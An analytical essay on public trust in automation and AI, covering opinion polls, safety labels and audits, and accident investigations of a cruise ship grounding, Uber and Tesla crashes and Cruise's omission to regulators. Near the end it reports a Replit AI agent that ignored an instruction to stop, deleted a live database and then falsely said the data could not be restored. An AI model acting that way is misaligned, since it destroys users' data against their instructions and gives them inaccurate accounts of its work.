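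A question about harm in daily life is also a poor test of trust in agents. A person can be alarmed that an agent broke into a company's servers without expecting one to affect her own daily life. Quinnipiac's question about the leaders of AI companies is closer to trust. In the same poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing harm. The September release includes no earlier figures for either question, so it doesn't show whether the share more concerned about agents had grown.

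Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) may already provide a better test. It surveyed American adults between 5 July and 1 August, so some people answered before the first disclosures and others after. If the two groups were otherwise similar, any difference in their trust would be fairly good evidence of the effect of the news.

Earlier polls about cars show how easily people can overestimate an incident's effect on public opinion. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports that the share of American drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars jumped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, then dipped to 66 per cent in 2024. AAA pointed to several recent, well-publicised incidents when commenting on the 2024 figure. Those incidents may have kept fear high, but they can't easily explain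 the jump a year earlier.

### Labels and audits

Most people say that safeguards would make them trust AI more. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people "would be more willing to trust an AI system" under eight conditions. The most popular was a right to keep one's data out of the system, at 86 per cent. Several others, including monitoring the system's accuracy, reached 84 per cent. Assurance from an independent third party came last, at 74 per cent. KPMG, whose member firms sell audits, helped to fund the study, but the low ranking of third-party assurance does not favour that business.

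Americans also strongly support outside checks as a policy. In Verasight's survey, 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. With support this high, the agent incidents had little room to increase it.

These answers probably overstate how much an audit or a label would affect trust. It is easy to agree with a sensible safeguard, and seven of Gillespie's eight safeguards scored between 82 and 86 per cent, which suggests that people approved of safeguards in general without weighing each one. Someone who says that a certificate would reassure her may not notice it when she installs an app. Supporting a rule also doesn't mean that it would increase a person's trust, because she can want audits because she distrusts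 the companies and still distrust them afterwards.

None of these surveys asked what people think an audit or a label certifies. Since most people can't name any law on AI, many would probably have to guess. An audit might cover how a company handles personal data, how it trains its staff or how often its system gives wrong answers, and a label could refer to any of these.

Researchers could test whether a data-protection label makes people trust an AI agent's answers more than they should. They could show people the same agent with no label, a data-protection label or an accuracy label, then ask how far they would trust its answers and what they thought the label meant. They would also need to vary the agent's actual accuracy. If the data-protection label raised trust in the answers as much as the accuracy label did, it would be causing unwarranted trust, even if the label was entirely true.

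## Accident investigations

Most people who answer surveys about AI have never been harmed by it, whereas accident investigators start from cases of harm. They use logs, recordings and interviews to work out what people believed and did before the accident. Some of the most detailed reports come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not assign legal blame and rarely names misplaced trust as the only cause.

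### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Lee and See use the *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse, but the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a longer chain of failures. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current.

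The receiver signalled the change with one second of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, and with the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its display. The receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. It also marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer, a different company, had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The map at the console therefore kept showing the ship on course.

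The officers relied on a separate alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. It could not detect this failure because both positions now came from the same speed and heading readings, so they had the same error. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the position from the GPS, so they were checking the GPS against itself. A working Loran-C receiver, which uses radio signals from land, would have exposed the error. Two officers said they had occasionally compared the two systems, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

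On the second evening, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. He couldn't see it through the glare on the water but assumed it was the right buoy. It was probably a different one, about 15 nautical miles from the right one. The second officer, who took over at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes can't normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At 22:25 the ship ran aground, 17 nautical miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost business cost about $7 million. The error had lasted more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 that Lee and See give.

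Overtrust is a good explanation for the missed checks. The GPS had worked well for over three years, and the NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought they did not need a second source of position. Their trust may have matched the receiver's long-run record fairly well, but it did not fall when the receiver failed, so it lacked what Lee and See call temporal specificity.

The officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, but they had often seen them during brief signal problems and may have learned to ignore them. They probably did not know that their alarm could not detect this kind of failure. They had trained only on the job, and the cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's course. Better training might have taught them the alarm's limits, and a better design would have shown at the console that the position was only an estimate. The second officer also told the captain that he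 had seen a buoy when he had not, which neither poor training nor poor design would excuse.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

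The car's software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was looking down until about a second before the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked at the area where it lay for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

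The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. This is plausible, because she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. But the car had also handed control back to her about 19 minutes before the crash, a recent reminder that she might have to take over. Someone who streams a show at work may trust the car too much, or may be bored and willing to take a risk. Her glances show how much she relied on the car, but not which of these was the reason.

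Uber's management is a stronger explanation than lack of training, since the NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. It had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

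The pedestrian had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have affected her decision to cross. But she had not chosen to rely on the car, and no display inside it could have helped her judge what it would do.

### Tesla's Autopilot

The Tempe car was an experiment with a paid operator. Tesla sold Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision, to ordinary drivers. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

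| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 |
| Car was using a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" | 75 |
| Other | 37 |
| Set aside as unclear, unrelated or another vehicle's fault | 377 |

The total of 956 is therefore a poor measure of the harm Autopilot did. The 211 frontal crashes are the best evidence of inattention. Thirteen of them were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the 211 crashes, and in 59 of those it would have been visible for at least five seconds. Among drivers whose reactions NHTSA could check, most braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

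These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so the checks were a poor test of whether they were watching. A second design problem was that turning the wheel switched off the automatic steering but could leave the car controlling its speed. In the 111 accidental cases, drivers apparently did not realise that they were now steering, much as the officers on the *Royal Majesty* missed a change in what their ship's system was doing.

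NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests the driver is not in control, while other carmakers use words like "assist". In closing the investigation, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The argument about the name is reasonable, but the findings include no measurements of drivers' expectations or how the name affected them. Researchers could measure that effect by giving people the same car under different names and recording how often they looked away from the road.

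Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards on over 2 million vehicles* lists changes including more prominent alerts and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla agreed to the recall without accepting the regulator's analysis. By January 2026 nearly 99 per cent of the cars had received the software update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

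In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had been in at least 20 crashes. That number means little unless we know how far the cars had driven. It is more worrying that testers who covered the cabin camera found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Drivers could also reverse part of the remedy, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024).

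Courts have had to divide responsibility for crashes between driver and manufacturer. In 2019 a driver in Florida using Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone, ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

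Tesla appealed the $243M verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims argue that he had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both could be true, since a driver can be careless partly because he expects the car to cope. The jury's figure of 33 per cent assigns responsibility and does not measure how much the Autopilot name or the marketing raised his trust.

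### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It had not detected where she was, so it then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Nobody was in the driver's seat, so inattention and poor operator training can't explain the dragging.

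The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, reported in January 2024 that the company had shown regulators a video of the crash the day after it happened but had not told them about the dragging. It had meant the video to show them this without explanation. In some of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that the company's leaders had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid for the report, so that last finding warrants some caution.

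California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November 2024 the company admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

This case is about trust in an evaluation, which Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. Passengers can't test how a taxi behaves after a collision, so they depend on regulators, who in turn depend on the company. The missing fact mattered because it revealed a fault separate from the first impact, which another driver had caused. A regulator who knew only about the impact could reasonably have kept trusting the taxis. The omission was also a good reason to doubt Cruise's other safety claims, which came from the same people.

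### An agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restoration worked. He described the incident in posts on X.

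Lemkin was following the work closely and had already complained that the agent made up data. If he overtrusted it, it was in assuming that a written instruction would stop it. The larger fault was in the design, because nothing prevented the agent from changing the live database while it was working on the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit sells the agent to people who can't program, and they are the least likely to know that test and live databases should be separate.

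The false report could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data he could still recover. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". Nobody could check this apparent explanation, and it didn't help Lemkin predict which commands the agent might run next. The evidence comes from a customer's posts and a chief executive's reply, so it is much thinner than an NTSB report, though Masad did confirm the deletion in his reply.

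### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Investigators know the outcome, so they know which warnings mattered. The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* heard about some unexpected lights during a watch in which every display looked normal. He should have checked them, but they probably seemed less significant at the time than they do in a report on the grounding. Investigators also rarely hear about voyages on which officers skipped the same checks and arrived safely. If they judge reliance by its result, they will count this behaviour as overreliance only when an accident follows.

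Studying only crashes also exaggerates how inattentive drivers usually are. Suppose drivers using automation meet 100,000 hazards and are watching the road for 90 per cent of them. They crash once in 100 hazards when they are not watching and once in 5,000 when they are. Inattentive drivers will have 100 crashes and attentive drivers 18, so about 85 per cent of the crashes will involve inattention. If drivers of ordinary cars looked away equally often, with the same risks, an investigator would find the same 85 per cent there. The investigator could conclude that looking away is dangerous, but not that automation made drivers do it.

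To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare similar drivers on similar roads with and without the system. NHTSA could not make that comparison reliably because Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar equipment, and airbags inflate in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. The regulator did compare Autopilot's design with rival systems and found its driver monitoring unusually weak for how much it let the car do. That supports the regulator's finding of a defect but doesn't provide a crash rate.

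Investigations are better than experiments at showing what happens when a system fails after a long period of good service. Researchers could not give participants three years of accurate positions and then loosen a cable, or expose them to a fatal crash if they looked away. In the evacuation robot experiment, the participants who followed the robot had known it for only a few minutes. Field studies can follow pilots or drivers for years as they get used to a system, but most will end before a serious failure occurs.

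Investigators can also trace a failure through several organisations. In the case of the *Royal Majesty*, they found that two manufacturers had made different assumptions about invalid data. An experiment on the ship's display would probably have started with a working autopilot and so missed this mismatch.

Some of the missing comparisons would be fairly easy to make, since Uber had recordings of its other operators on its test roads. If they looked down as often as the operator in Tempe, her behaviour was normal for the job, and dismissing her would have done little to prevent another crash. If they rarely looked down, the case for blaming her would be stronger.
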